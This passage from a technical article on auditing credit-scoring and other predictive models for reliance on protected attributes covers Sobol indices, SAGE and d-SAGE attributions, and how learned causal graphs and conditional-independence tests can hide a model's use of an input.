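
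### Measuring the output instead of the loss

Switching to another loss-based measure may not help. In the example, Fisher and colleagues' ratio for A is exactly 1, which they define as no reliance, because a scrambled A adds the same error as the real one.

In *Testing Conditional Independence in Supervised Learning Algorithms*, Watson and Wright (2019) replace an input with a knockoff, a synthetic copy that has the same relationship to the other inputs but carries no further information about Y, and measure the resulting rise in loss. If A ⟂ Y | X, the real A carries no further information about Y either, so the expected loss stays the same for any model. That is the right result for their test of conditional independence, but it doesn't show whether the model relies on A.

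The auditor can avoid the problem by measuring changes in the output:

E[Var(f | all other inputs)]

This is the total Sobol index of the input, which engineers use to find which inputs matter in a computer simulation. *Factor Importance Ranking and Selection using Total Indices* (2024) traces it to work by Sobol in 1993 and by Homma and Saltelli in 1996. In the example, the index is 0.1875 for the model that uses A and 0 for the one that doesn't. Many authors divide it by the variance of the output, here 1.75, which gives 0.107 for the model that uses A. *An approximation theoretic perspective of the Sobol' indices with dependent variables* (2018) interprets the index as an approximation error. In the example, the best imitation of the deployed model has a mean squared error of 0.1875 if the imitation can't use A.

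An auditor with query access can estimate it without any repayment records:

1. Take a past application and get its score.
2. Draw a new value of A from its distribution among people with the same other inputs.
3. Submit the application again with the new value.
4. Square the difference between the two scores and halve it.
5. Repeat for many applications and average the results.

With 1,000 applications, the standard error in the example is about 0.008. The index also detects interactions. If a model multiplies two independent inputs with mean zero, neither input changes the average output by itself, but both have a positive total index.

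Bénesse, Gamboa and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness seen as Global Sensitivity Analysis*, proposed this index, among others, for measuring fairness. They compared it with the first-order index, the share of the output's variance that the attribute can predict by itself. Their inputs were also standard normal with a correlation of 0.5. For a model equal to 2X, the attribute's first-order index was 0.25, but its total index was zero because the model doesn't use it. For 0.7X + 0.3A, the first-order index was 0.53 and the total index was 0.09. Most of what the attribute predicted about the output therefore came through its correlation with X.

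Bénesse and colleagues also define a version of the index for whole distributions. It measures how often a change in the attribute moves the score across a threshold, averaged over possible thresholds. A lender that approves everyone above a fixed score uses only one threshold, so an auditor could apply the ordinary index to its yes-or-no decisions.

*On quantile oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) notes that total indices can add up to less than the output's variance when inputs are correlated. They therefore can't be treated as shares of that variance. In the example, the indices are 0.1875 for A and 0.75 for X, which add up to 0.9375, but the variance is 1.75.

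An auditor who wants shares can use Gnasso's measure, which applies Shapley's rule to the output's variance instead of the model's accuracy. The measure is never negative, and it is zero only if no restricted model's output changes with the input. A's share is 0.594 for the model that uses A and 0.125 for the model that doesn't, so the measure puts the two models in the right order but still assigns a positive share to an unused input.

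*Shapley effects and proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2023) applies a similar measure and an alternative, proportional marginal effects, to radiation doses from medical scans. With two inputs, proportional marginal effects split the variance in proportion to the inputs' total indices. A gets 20% for the model that uses it and 0% for the one that doesn't.

If other inputs determine A exactly, A can't vary once they are known, so its total index is zero no matter how heavily the model relies on it. For example, a file might record ethnic group in two columns, once as a name and once as a code. Each column then has a total index of zero, even if the model adds 50 points for one group.

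A strong correlation has a similar but weaker effect. For f = X + cA, the index is c²(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between A and X. With c = 0.5, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.99 reduces the index from 0.1875 to 0.005, although editing A still changes the score by the same amount. A low index can therefore mean either that the model hardly uses the input or that the input hardly varies among otherwise similar people.

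The auditor can treat duplicate columns as one input by drawing a new ethnic group, changing both columns to match, and keeping everything else fixed. For strongly correlated inputs, they can also report the average change in score from a fixed edit, such as moving an applicant from north to south. For the penalising lender, postcode's total index is only 0.0064 when income and ethnic group are both known, but this edit lowers every applicant's score by 0.2. Some edited applications may describe people who don't exist. Fisher and colleagues define a second version of their ratio that avoids this by swapping values only between people who match on the other inputs, but with duplicate columns such a swap would never change anything.

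## When the learned graph declares a false independence

We now reverse the previous section's assumptions and suppose that the model is optimal but the graph may contain mistakes. A missed independence only adds computing time, but a false separation makes the program record a real contribution as zero. Because an optimal model's surpluses are never negative, this error can only lower an input's value.

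### Inputs that matter only together

The simplest false separation comes from exclusive-or, a rule that makes Y equal to 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. If both inputs are fair coins, neither one says anything about Y by itself, but together they determine it. With cross-entropy as the loss, the optimal model's surpluses are:

| Order of joining | First coin | Second coin |
|---|---|---|
| First, second | 0 | log 2 |
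| Second, first | log 2 | 0 |
| **SAGE value** | **½ log 2 = 0.347** | **½ log 2 = 0.347** |
| **d-SAGE value, empty graph** | **0** | **0** |

As with the payday and due date earlier, both PC and a greedy search that starts without arrows return the empty graph, because they evaluate one link at a time. Marx, Gretton and Mooij (2020) make this point in *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions*. With 1,000 records, adding both arrows would raise the log-likelihood by 693 for a BIC penalty of about 10, so the right graph scores much better, but the greedy search never reaches it.

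TABU search can find the missing dependence because it accepts a change that lowers the score when no change raises it. With only these three columns, adding any first arrow means that a second arrow into the same variable will raise the score a lot. With fifty columns, the search may use its extra steps on other arrows.

Noise doesn't remove the problem. If noise randomly flips Y one time in ten, each input is still independent of Y, and each should get 0.184 instead of zero. An uneven split between an input's values helps some algorithms. In the example where borrowers repay when their payday and due date fall in the same half of the month, suppose that 60% of paydays fall in the first half. People with an early due date then repay 60% of the time, and those with a late one repay 40% of the time. A greedy search would add an arrow from due date to repayment, then one from payday. PC would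 still delete the link between payday and repayment in its first round, because payday alone doesn't predict repayment.

Marx and colleagues propose a weaker assumption than faithfulness, under which an algorithm checks pairs of variables as well as single ones. Fifty inputs form only 1,225 pairs, so this is feasible, but it would miss a rule that depends on three inputs at once. The comparison of totals from the previous section also detects the error here, because the d-SAGE values add up to zero while the full model reduces the loss by 0.693.

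### Paths that cancel

Faithfulness also fails when effects cancel. In an example that Marx and colleagues take from Hesslow, contraceptive pills raise the risk of thrombosis directly and lower it equally by preventing pregnancy.

In a lending example, let age (A) and income (X) each have a variance of 1, with a correlation of 0.5, and let Y = X − 0.5A + noise. Older people earn more, which raises Y, but age also directly lowers Y by the same amount. PC therefore finds A and Y independent and deletes the link between them. Because it did not condition on income to separate them, PC makes income a collider and returns A → X ← Y.

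The arrow from repayment (Y) to income (X) is wrong, since repaying a loan doesn't raise past income. But the graph correctly shows that age and repayment are independent when nothing else is known and dependent when income is known. The program therefore skips only the term for adding age first, which is zero, and age gets its correct SAGE value of 0.094.

One more step in the path makes the result much worse. Suppose that age affects income, income affects savings, and Y = savings − 0.5 × age + noise. All three inputs have a variance of 1, with correlations of 0.625 between age and income and 0.8 between income and savings, so age and savings have a correlation of 0.5. Age and Y are again independent. PC deletes the link between them, and its later tests correctly remove age–savings and income–Y. What remains is a chain:

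age — income — savings — Y

This chain connects age to Y when nothing is known and separates them once income or savings is known. In fact, age and Y are independent when nothing is known, and learning income or savings makes them dependent.

| Already known | True surplus of age | d-SAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | Calculates it |
| Income | 0.152 | Enters 0 |
| Savings | 0.188 | Enters 0 |
| Income and savings | 0.152 | Enters 0 |

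The program calculates the one term that is zero and skips the rest. Age therefore gets a d-SAGE value of 0 instead of 0.107, even though the best possible model subtracts half the value of age. Marx and colleagues note that this longer kind of cancellation can be detected, because no graph fits all the independences. An auditor could notice that the finished chain connects age to Y even though PC deleted their link after finding them independent. GES would avoid the mistake with enough data, because normally distributed data satisfy the composition condition that its guarantee needs.

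Luther and colleagues conjecture that violations of faithfulness are "not vital" for d-SAGE, because the method requires the independences and not the causal structure. The conjecture holds for the three-variable cancellation but fails for exclusive-or and for PC on the longer chain.

### Near-cancellation and strong faithfulness

Exact cancellation would be a coincidence in repayment data, but a learning algorithm can't distinguish a very weak dependence from none. If age and Y in the chain above had a correlation of 0.03, a test at the 5% level on 1,000 borrowers would miss it about 84% of the time. PC would then usually return the same chain, and age would lose nearly the same amount.

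Zhang and Spirtes addressed this with a stronger assumption in *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* (2012), which first appeared in 2003. For normally distributed data, a distribution is λ-strong-faithful to a graph if

|partial correlation of X_i and X_j given X_S| > λ

whenever the graph connects X_i and X_j given S, while the correlation is zero whenever the graph separates them. Setting λ to zero gives ordinary faithfulness. With a positive λ, an analyst can work out how many records PC needs, and the required λ shrinks roughly like 1/√n for a fixed number of variables.

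This assumption often fails. Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2012), in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, explain why by counting the ways to come close to an independence. Three variables with arrows between every pair have six, because any of the three arrows can be weak and effects can nearly cancel in three ways. Larger graphs have many more. Uhler and colleagues drew random ten-node graphs with an average of two neighbours per node and arrow strengths spread evenly between −1 and 1. Nearly all of them failed at λ = 0.1, about 90% at 0.01, and about 70% at 0.001. The usual 5% test needs roughly 38,000 records to count an observed partial correlation of 0.01 as dependence.

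Keeping every arrow strong made failures rarer in sparse graphs, but hardly helped in dense ones, where many paths can cancel each other.

These failure rates overstate the risk to an audit in two ways. A ten-node graph fails if any one of up to 11,520 statements is nearly violated, and only 2,304 of those statements involve Y. Also, a weak dependence usually hides a small term. For linear effects and normally distributed data, the surplus that a false separation deletes is

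r² · Var(Y | X_S)

where r is the partial correlation of the input and Y given S. If r is 0.06, the program loses 0.36% of the variance that was left to explain. The chain shows when this reassurance fails. PC deleted the link because of a weak dependence with nothing known, but the graph then separated age from Y in other coalitions, where the dependence was strong.

*Since Faithfulness Fails* (Olko, Gajewski et al., 2025) extended the work to nonlinear relationships by using rank correlations. Even for six-node graphs averaging one neighbour per node, only about half of the distributions were strongly faithful at λ = 0.03, and 20% at λ = 0.1.

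They also tested how much data it takes to recover a graph when the search is perfect. They simulated 90 datasets from five-node graphs, using small neural networks to model the effects between nodes. There are only 29,281 directed acyclic graphs on five nodes, so they could score every one. For every possible set of parents, they trained separate networks of the same design as those that had generated the data.

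| Records | Graphs recovered, out of 90 |
|---|---|
| 80 | 6 |
| 250 | 26 |
| 2,500 | 34 |
| 8,000 | 35 |

More than tripling the data from 2,500 records led to the recovery of one more graph. Nazaret and Blei had attributed GES's errors to its search, but the search couldn't explain the errors here, because in some datasets wrong graphs scored better than the right one. Recovery in this experiment means getting the whole equivalence class right, which is more than an auditor needs. A graph with one extra arrow counts as a failure but never causes a wrong skip. Olko and colleagues don't report how many of the failures involved missing arrows.

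### No test detects every dependence

Better tests can't completely solve the problem. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, proved a limit for continuous data. Suppose a test falsely reports a dependence at most 5% of the time for every continuous distribution in which conditional independence holds. Then for every continuous distribution in which it doesn't hold, the test has at most a 5% chance of detecting the dependence, which is no better than a random guess.

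*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the thirtieth decimal place of one variable affects two others. The two look strongly dependent even after an analyst adjusts for the first variable, but someone who could read that digit would find them independent. For any real conditional dependence, some conditionally independent distribution of this sort produces almost identical data. A test that must not report dependence for that distribution will therefore also miss the real dependence.

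When deciding which features to skip, however, a false alarm is the less harmful error. By Shah and Peters' theorem, a test's power cannot exceed its worst-case false-alarm rate, so an auditor who tolerates false alarms can have a powerful test.

The limit also doesn't apply when the known variables have only a few values. If income is recorded in two bands, for example, the analyst can run an ordinary independence test within each band. But the values have to repeat across records, because *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2021) proves a similar limit for discrete variables when two records rarely share the same values, as happens when ten yes-or-no columns divide 1,000 borrowers.

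Most tests used in practice have a weaker guarantee. For each independent distribution, the false-alarm rate eventually settles at 5% or below, but no fixed number of records is enough for all of them. Researchers twice published arguments that such a test could detect every dependence given enough data, but both arguments had gaps. *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable* (Sutherland, 2026) shows that this is impossible, because every such test has some dependent distributions for which the detection rate stays barely above the false-alarm rate, no matter how much data arrives.

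Sutherland also gives a more useful result. Let Δ be a measure of conditional dependence between 0 and 1, and let δ be the smallest dependence that the analyst cares about. The test reports dependence with probability

α + (1 − α) · min(1, Δ̂/δ)

where Δ̂ is the estimate of Δ from the data and α is the false-alarm rate. Given enough data, this test detects every dependence of at least δ, and it detects weaker ones more often than it raises false alarms. An auditor could use the same formula to decide which terms to calculate. With α = 5%, the program would calculate every term at least 5% of the time, and about half the time if the estimated dependence were half of δ. This would also provide a random sample of the terms it might otherwise skip.

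An analyst can also regain power by making assumptions about the data. If the lender assigned an input at random, its distribution given the other inputs is known and a valid test exists. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2026) reviews tests that assume smoothness, meaning that people with nearly equal incomes behave alike. *Testing conditional independence under isotonicity* (2025) instead assumes that a relationship runs in one direction, for example that the share of people living in the north never falls as income rises. An auditor may find this easier to defend than a technical smoothness condition.

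He et al. studied why popular conditional independence tests fail on less contrived data. In their main example, the correlation between two variables follows a sine wave as a third variable changes. The correlation averages zero, so the generalised covariance measure misses the dependence. A kernel test can detect it, but only if the distance within which records count as similar is narrow enough to show the pattern and wide enough to leave enough records to compare.

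They suggest choosing the distance that maximises power, but this can increase false alarms when the regressions that adjust for the third variable are poor. In one simulation with a nominal rate of 5%, the test raised false alarms 21% of the time and missed no dependences. In another, it raised false alarms 10% of the time and missed 8% of dependences. A scientist might prefer the second result, but the first is better for deciding what to skip because the test missed no dependences.

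### Hidden causes and missing applicants

Marx and colleagues list two further assumptions behind most causal graphs: the dataset includes every common cause, and nobody has selected which records it contains. Loan files usually violate both assumptions.

A hidden cause doesn't have to produce a false separation, since GES can return a valid independence map without recording it. The danger comes from algorithms that assume hidden causes away. Suppose that unrecorded family wealth raises both income and repayment, and that income has no effect of its own. Some borrowers receive randomly assigned hours of training, which raise income, and some receive a randomly assigned rent rebate, which raises repayment:

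training → income ↔ repayment ← rebate

As in the course and voucher example, PC's rules point the middle link both ways. If the software resolves this conflict by drawing income → repayment, the graph separates training from repayment once income is known. But knowing income makes training informative about repayment. Of two people with the same income, the one who needed more training to reach it probably comes from a poorer family and is less likely to repay.

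If every cause is equally strong, with a variance of 1, training has a surplus of 0.167 after income and a SAGE value of 0.083, but d-SAGE gives training a value of zero. FCI with m-separation handles this case correctly because it keeps both arrowheads.

Selection is harder to fix. A lender sees repayment only for the people it accepted, so the graph describes only accepted applicants. The model from the first section scored high earners 0.9 in the north and 0.7 in the south, and low earners 0.6 and 0.4. If the lender accepts everyone above 0.65, the data contains only high earners. They repay 90% of the time wherever they live, so the graph links repayment to nothing, even though repayment depends heavily on income among all applicants.

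The file can mislead even if it contains people from both income bands. Suppose half of low earners are reliable and repay 90% of the time, while the other half repay 30%. A loan officer interviews low earners and accepts only the reliable ones, without recording why. Accepted borrowers then repay 90% of the time in both bands, and a perfectly learned graph separates income from repayment.

Calculating the skipped terms from the same file wouldn't help, since SAGE would also show no contribution from income. The auditor needs repayment records for people the lender would normally reject, perhaps from a small random sample that it accepts anyway. An auditor who only wants to know whether the *model* relies on an input can avoid the problem with query access, because the total Sobol index doesn't require repayment records and can be calculated over all applicants.

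### Disagreement on real data

Nobody knows the true graph for real people, but an auditor can check whether different algorithms agree. Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Humility*, ran PC, FCI and GES on the same columns of the UCI Adult data, which analysts often use to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. They looked for directed paths from personal characteristics to income:

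- PC drew an arrow from sex to income, along with several indirect paths through variables such as marital status and working hours.
- GES returned a much sparser graph. It kept a direct path from sex but had no directed path from race to income.
- FCI found a fully directed path only from marital status. It left the direction of many other links open.

An auditor who ran only GES might report that race has no effect on income. Zanna and colleagues warn against this conclusion because the finding depends on the algorithm and on which variables were recorded. The data don't include inherited wealth or unequal access to education, for example.

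The finding also isn't enough to determine which features d-SAGE can skip, because skipping requires d-separation. Two variables with no directed path between them can still be connected through a common cause, as postcode and repayment are in the lending graph. An auditor would have to run the d-separation check on each of the three graphs and compare the results.

Zanna and colleagues suggest recording whether each finding is stable across reasonable alternatives, sensitive to assumptions, or unresolved. The same labels would suit skipped terms.

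Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms*, compared learned graphs with one they drew up with a medical expert. The data covered 299 heart-failure patients and 13 variables, and the expert graph had 27 links. They ignored the direction of the links in the comparison.

| Algorithm | Expert links found | Recall | Extra links |
|---|---|---|---|
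| PC | 7 | 0.26 | 4 |
| FCI | 7 | 0.26 | 4 |
| GES | 6 | 0.22 | 1 |
| ICA-LiNGAM | 10 | 0.37 | 3 |

ICA-LiNGAM uses the shape of the distributions as well as independences, but it still missed 17 of the 27 links. GES had the highest precision, with just one extra link, but extra links only add computing time. FCI left some variables without any links, and the skipping rule would assign such an input zero in every coalition.

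The expert graph is an imperfect standard. It relies on one expert and the medical literature, and it contains cycles, which none of the four algorithms is designed to recover. Some of its links may also be too weak to matter for prediction. Still, an auditor should expect graphs learned from 299 patients to leave out real dependences.

### Education in the drug-consumption data

Such false separations may also explain why skipping about 38% of the terms cut education's value by about a third in the nicotine experiment from the previous section. The data covered 1,885 people and twelve inputs, and TABU search learned the graph in 0.035 seconds.

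Luther and colleagues computed the d-SAGE values from the finished SAGE runs by replacing every term that d-SAGE would skip based on the graph with a zero. Both sets of values therefore use the same orders and simulations, so the drop in education's value is exactly the contribution of its skipped terms. If d-SAGE skipped education as often as it skipped inputs overall, education's average skipped term was about 80% as large as its average kept term.

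These terms were positive on balance, so a suboptimal model can't explain the fall. The remaining explanations are false separations and estimation error. False separations are plausible because, with 1,885 records, the BIC requires even an arrow that adds only one parameter to pass the equivalent of a test at the 0.6% level. Estimation error could arise if the program simulates the other inputs badly when education is unknown, which can make learning education appear to help more than it does. Averaging five runs reduces random error but doesn't correct a fault that all five share.

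An auditor could tell the two apart by testing directly whether education predicts nicotine use in the coalitions with the largest skipped terms. Repeating the calculation with another way of simulating the inputs would also help. Luther and colleagues note that education still ranks fairly high after the reduction. That may be enough for a list of useful features, but an audit should explain why education lost a third of its value, because education can stand in for ethnic group or class.

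### Skipping more cautiously

Learning a graph is fast enough that an auditor can learn many. To **bootstrap** the graph, the auditor samples the records with replacement to get a new dataset of the same size, learns a graph from it, and repeats this perhaps 100 times. At the speed of the nicotine experiment, 100 graphs would take under four seconds. The program then skips a term only if enough of the graphs separate the input from Y.

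The number of resampled graphs that must agree before a feature is skipped matters a lot. In the earlier example of a thousand borrowers, southerners repaid five percentage points less often than northerners on the same income, but the graph chosen by BIC omitted this effect. By a standard approximation, the arrow from postcode to repayment would appear in only about 5% of the resampled graphs, so a majority vote would still skip postcode. Requiring all 100 graphs to agree would almost certainly ensure that the postcode term is calculated, but it would also give up many true separations, because small chance differences put unnecessary arrows into a few graphs.

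Bootstrapping addresses errors caused by chance, so it helps much less with exclusive-or, where nearly every resampled graph lacks the same two arrows for the same reason. **Agreement between algorithms** can catch errors that come from one method's assumptions, if the methods differ. PC and FCI found identical links in the heart-failure data, but they are so similar that their agreement added little evidence. PC and GES differ more, but both look at one link at a time and miss exclusive-or. A sensible combination is to skip a term only if PC, FCI and a score-based search all separate the input from Y, and then to compare the totals.

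The safest rule is never to skip the inputs that matter most to the audit. The program calculates every term for protected attributes and suspected proxies, even when the graph implies independence, and skips terms only for the other inputs. This protects those inputs from every false separation described above, although it can't correct for rejected applicants missing from the file. If three of 50 inputs are on the protected list, the extra work is at most 6% of a full SAGE run. In the nicotine experiment, putting education on the list would have meant calculating at most a twelfth of the terms, and education would have kept its full SAGE value.

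## Putting the model's output into the graph

d-SAGE's graph contains the outcome Y, but the audit is about the model output Ŷ. The obvious repair is to put Ŷ in the graph instead, and to skip a term only when the graph separates the input from Ŷ. If the separations are true, this works for every model. When X_j ⟂ Ŷ | X_S,

f_{S∪j} = E[Ŷ | X_S, X_j] = E[Ŷ | X_S] = f_S

so adding the input doesn't change the restricted model's predictions, and the surplus is zero under any loss. The model doesn't have to be optimal, as it did when the graph contained Y.

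The repair also removes much of the saving. In a correct graph, every input that the model reads has an arrow into Ŷ, and no set of nodes can d-separate two nodes joined by an arrow. The program can therefore skip terms only for inputs that the model doesn't read. Suppose the lender's file contains ethnic group (A), income and postcode. If the lender scores on income alone, the program skips seven of the 18 terms, as it did with Y. If the lender also uses postcode to penalise southerners, the program skips only two terms, both for A when A comes last.

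The auditor would also need a graph that correctly shows which inputs the model reads, but the audit is supposed to find that out. Several researchers have therefore used graphs and independence tests on Ŷ to look for reliance directly, rather than to save computation.

### Learning which features drive the output

Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, studied image classifiers. The inputs are pixels, which mean little individually, so they described each image with features that people understand, such as the shape of a bird's wing. They then ran FCI, which allows for hidden common causes, on the features and Ŷ. The only background knowledge they supplied was that Ŷ causes none of the features. In the resulting graph, an arrow from a feature to Ŷ means that the feature is a cause of the output, and a circle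 at the feature's end means that it may be one. A two-headed arrow means that the feature and Ŷ share a hidden cause and neither causes the other. If there is no link, the two are independent given some set of the other recorded features.

Sani and colleagues first tried this on 5,000 simulated images containing horizontal bars, vertical bars, circles and rectangles. Only vertical bars and circles made the outcome more likely, but rectangles appeared more often alongside circles. A neural network trained on the pixels predicted the outcome with 81% accuracy. They then left circles out of the list of features, as an auditor might do by mistake. FCI correctly marked vertical bars as a possible cause of the output and drew a two-headed arrow between rectangles and the output, indicating that the list lacked a common cause of the two.

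They also studied two classifiers trained on real images. They bootstrapped the graphs to see how stable the links were.

| | Birds | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 3,538 | 239 |
| Task | Nine groups of species | Pneumonia or not |
| Test accuracy | 87% | 75% |
| Features | 26 | 7 |
| Resampled graphs | 50 | 100 |
| Most stable causes or possible causes | Wing shape, wing pattern, tail shape | Atelectasis, infiltration, effusion |

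The three X-ray findings are collapsed lung tissue, cloudy patches in the lung and fluid around it. Sani and colleagues found this reassuring because all three are relevant to pneumonia. However, the control images came from patients whose radiology reports had "no findings", and the seven features came from the same reports. Every control should therefore have a zero for all seven features, so any finding identifies a pneumonia image. The network might respond to something else that differs between the two groups, and the common findings would still be associated with its output.

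A missing link is weak evidence that the model ignores a feature. In the bird study, FCI removed a link if a test at the 5% level failed to detect dependence given some set of up to four other features. Averin and colleagues list faithfulness and correct statistical decisions among the assumptions of this kind of algorithm.

The method's main advantage is that it needs only logged outputs, so an auditor can use it on a proprietary model without querying the model.

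### Testing independence from the output

Reimers, Runge and Denzler, in *Using Causal Inference to Globally Understand Black Box Predictors Beyond Saliency Maps*, test one feature at a time, without learning a graph, by checking whether it is independent of Ŷ given the true label Y. They condition on Y because a feature's association with the output may come only through the label. For example, if a classifier separates red circles from green squares by shape alone, its output still correlates with colour.

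In their experiment, each example was an 8 × 8 grid of random numbers, and the task was to estimate α, which controlled how spread out the numbers were. They tested whether each of four estimators used the grid's mean or its standard deviation, and counted a p-value below 0.01 as evidence that the estimator used that feature.

| Estimator | p-value for mean | p-value for standard deviation | Conclusion |
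|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation formula | 0.51 | 0.001 | Uses standard deviation |
| Neural network | 0.46 | 0.009 | Uses standard deviation |
| Linear model | 0.005 | 0.37 | Uses mean |
| Oracle that reports α | 0.06 | 0.07 | Uses neither |

The linear model is the kind of case d-SAGE can miss. The mean provides almost no information about α, so a graph containing Y would probably separate the two, but the test on Ŷ still detects that the model uses the mean.

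If a model predicts perfectly, as the oracle does, its output can't vary once Y is known, so it is independent of every feature given Y. A network that got every answer right by computing the standard deviation would therefore pass the test, even though it relies on that feature.

The test can also flag features that the model doesn't use. Reimers and colleagues assume that the label is the only source of association among the features, which isn't true of loan applicants. Suppose the model scores people on income alone. Among borrowers in the lending data who repaid, northerners have an average score of 0.83 and southerners 0.72, because more of the northerners are high earners. The test would wrongly indicate that the model uses postcode.

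For an audit of reliance, it makes more sense to condition on the other inputs than on the label. Ferrara, Abrate and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing for Demographic Bias in Opaque Rankings*, do this for rankings of people, such as job applicants, when the auditor can't query the system. Their method, CONDOR, tests whether the ranking is independent of a protected attribute given the task-relevant features:

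1. Remove from both the ranking and the protected attribute whatever a kernel regression can predict from the task features.
2. Measure the remaining association on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. Simulate new values of the protected attribute from its distribution given the task features, and measure the association again. Repeat this 1,000 times.
4. Report how often the simulated values give an association at least as strong as the real one. This is the p-value.

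They pair this with an ordinary independence test that ignores the task features, and interpret the two results together:

| | Independent given task features | Dependent given task features |
|---|---|---|
| **Independent overall** | No influence | Causally impossible |
| **Dependent overall** | Indirect influence, through task features | Direct influence |

An auditor can conclude that a feature directly influences the output only if the file contains everything else the system used. If a ranking system uses postcodes and the auditor's file lacks them, the ranking may depend on ethnic group given the recorded features, even though the system never uses ethnic group.

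"No influence" means only that neither test detected a dependence. Ferrara and colleagues built rankings from a weighted mix of two scores, one based on task features and the other on protected attributes. On COMPAS data for 6,172 defendants, every method they compared returned "no influence" when the protected score had a weight below 0.5. They call this correct, but the rankings used the protected attributes by construction whenever that weight was above zero, so the influence may have been too weak to detect.

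In their most realistic experiment, they used five public datasets and found a direct influence of race in the UCI Adult data. But they used the dataset's own target column, which records who had a high income, as the ranking. The result is therefore about Y and doesn't show that any model relied on race.

### When known variables determine the output

Ferrara and colleagues expect a ranking to pass their conditional test if the task features contain all the information about the protected attribute, even if the ranking system reads that attribute directly. The attribute adds no information once those features are known. Passing in this case is one of several problems that arise when some variables determine others exactly.

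A deployed model usually has no randomness, so its inputs determine Ŷ. Once they are all known, Ŷ has only one possible value and is independent of everything. Shachter states this as a general rule for any variable that the known variables determine. An auditor testing an input must therefore condition on all the other inputs but not on that one. If Ŷ is independent of the tested input given the others, the output doesn't vary with that input among applicants who actually occur, which is equivalent to a total Sobol index of zero. Like that index, the test misses reliance on an input that the others determine.

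The output can also determine the inputs. The penalising lender gives scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, one for each combination of income and postcode, so anyone who knows a score can work out both. Suppose an auditor runs PC on ethnic group, income, postcode and Ŷ, and every test gives the right answer:

1. All six pairs are dependent when nothing is known, so PC keeps every link.
2. Given Ŷ, income and postcode can't vary, so each is independent of ethnic group. PC deletes both links. It also deletes income–postcode, which are independent given ethnic group.
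3. Given income and postcode, Ŷ can't vary, so PC deletes its link to ethnic group.

The only remaining edges join Ŷ to income and to postcode, so ethnic group is unconnected. The graph implies that scores are unrelated to ethnic group, although the average score is 0.80 in one group and 0.50 in the other. The auditor can prevent this error by never conditioning on Ŷ when testing a pair of inputs. Ŷ is never needed to separate two inputs, because it doesn't cause any of them.

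### Postcode and region

That precaution doesn't help when one input determines another. Suppose the file has columns for postcode and region, and each postcode lies in a single region. The model uses income and region but not postcode. Incomes are the same everywhere, and the model subtracts 0.2 from the score of anyone in the south, so northerners average 0.75 and southerners 0.55.

| Known | Test | Result | Reason |
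|---|---|---|---|
| Region | Postcode and Ŷ | Independent | The model doesn't read postcode |
| Postcode | Region and Ŷ | Independent | Postcode already determines region |

PC therefore deletes both links. The resulting graph connects the score only to income, so the southern penalty doesn't appear in it. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (Günther, Ninad and Runge, 2023) describes the same failure in a chain X → Y → Z where X determines Y. FCI also has this problem because it starts by deleting links in the same way.

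The tests are correct here, but no graph can represent their results. In any directed acyclic graph, if region separates postcode from Ŷ, and postcode separates region from Ŷ, then Ŷ must be separated from both when nothing is conditioned on. But Ŷ depends on region. *Factored Space Models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) uses this argument to show that variables with exact relationships generally have no faithful graph. Its example is a list of numbers, their average, and a third variable that depends only on the average. Marx and colleagues also list exact relationships as one way faithfulness can fail.

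Researchers have modified the learning algorithms to detect exact relationships. *Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* (2021) describes several versions. One adds rules to the independence tests, another checks whether any uncertainty about one variable remains once others are known, and a third checks whether two variables provide the same information about another. These methods leave the direction of some arrows undetermined and assume there are no hidden common causes.

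An auditor can often solve the problem more simply by treating postcode and region as a single location input. This works if no postcode appears with two regions, which the auditor can easily check. Sani and colleagues similarly assume that none of their features determines another, and suggest selecting features in advance to ensure this.

A score-based search can also help. Region and postcode predict the model's score equally well, but region needs fewer parameters, so an arrow from region gets a better BIC. If two columns were identical, though, the search would choose between them arbitrarily.

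### What D-separation repairs

If the auditor already knows the correct graph and which variables are exact functions of others, they can use a stricter rule to find the extra independences. Pearl, Geiger and Verma (1989) call this rule D-separation, with a capital D, in *Conditional Independence and Its Representations*. It keeps the two conditions for an active path and adds a third, that the known variables must not determine any node on the path. Verma and Pearl had described the same idea a year earlier as ID-separation.

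*Causal Reasoning with Bipartite Graphical Causal Models* (Mooij, 2026) restates the rule for systems of equations and clarifies that the third condition applies only to non-colliders. You can find the determined variables by starting with the known ones, adding any exact function whose parents are all in the set, and repeating until there is nothing left to add.

The correct graph for the lender with two location columns is

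postcode → region → Ŷ ← income

Under ordinary d-separation, region and Ŷ are connected even when postcode is known, because an arrow joins them. Under D-separation, the path is blocked because postcode determines region, which is the right answer. The 1989 definition of D-separation covers this case because it applies to every node on the path, including the two at its ends, although Garrabrant and colleagues write that D-separation doesn't cover cases like this.

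Pearl and colleagues report that D-separation is sound and complete for graphs where some variables are exact functions of others, meaning that it finds every independence that follows from the graph and the list of determined variables, and no false ones. However, it needs a correct graph to start from, so it can't restore the links that PC deleted.

Putting the model's output into the graph also doesn't make skipping a better test of reliance. With d-separation, a program could skip region whenever postcode came earlier in the order. The true surplus would be zero, even though the model reads region and not postcode. The program could also skip postcode whenever region came first. With every surplus correct, the two columns would get equal SAGE values, so the auditor still couldn't tell which one the model used.

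### A model adjusted for equal group averages

Independence from Ŷ can also hide reliance when no input determines another. Let A be a protected attribute and let X be income, with

X = 0.5A + u

where u is independent of A. A lender that scored people on X alone would give higher average scores to people with higher values of A. To remove the difference, the lender uses

Ŷ = X − 0.5A

This equals u, so the score is independent of A. But if the auditor raises A by one unit and holds income fixed, every applicant's score falls by 0.5. The model treats people with the same income differently according to A, and a test that only compares scores between groups would not detect this.

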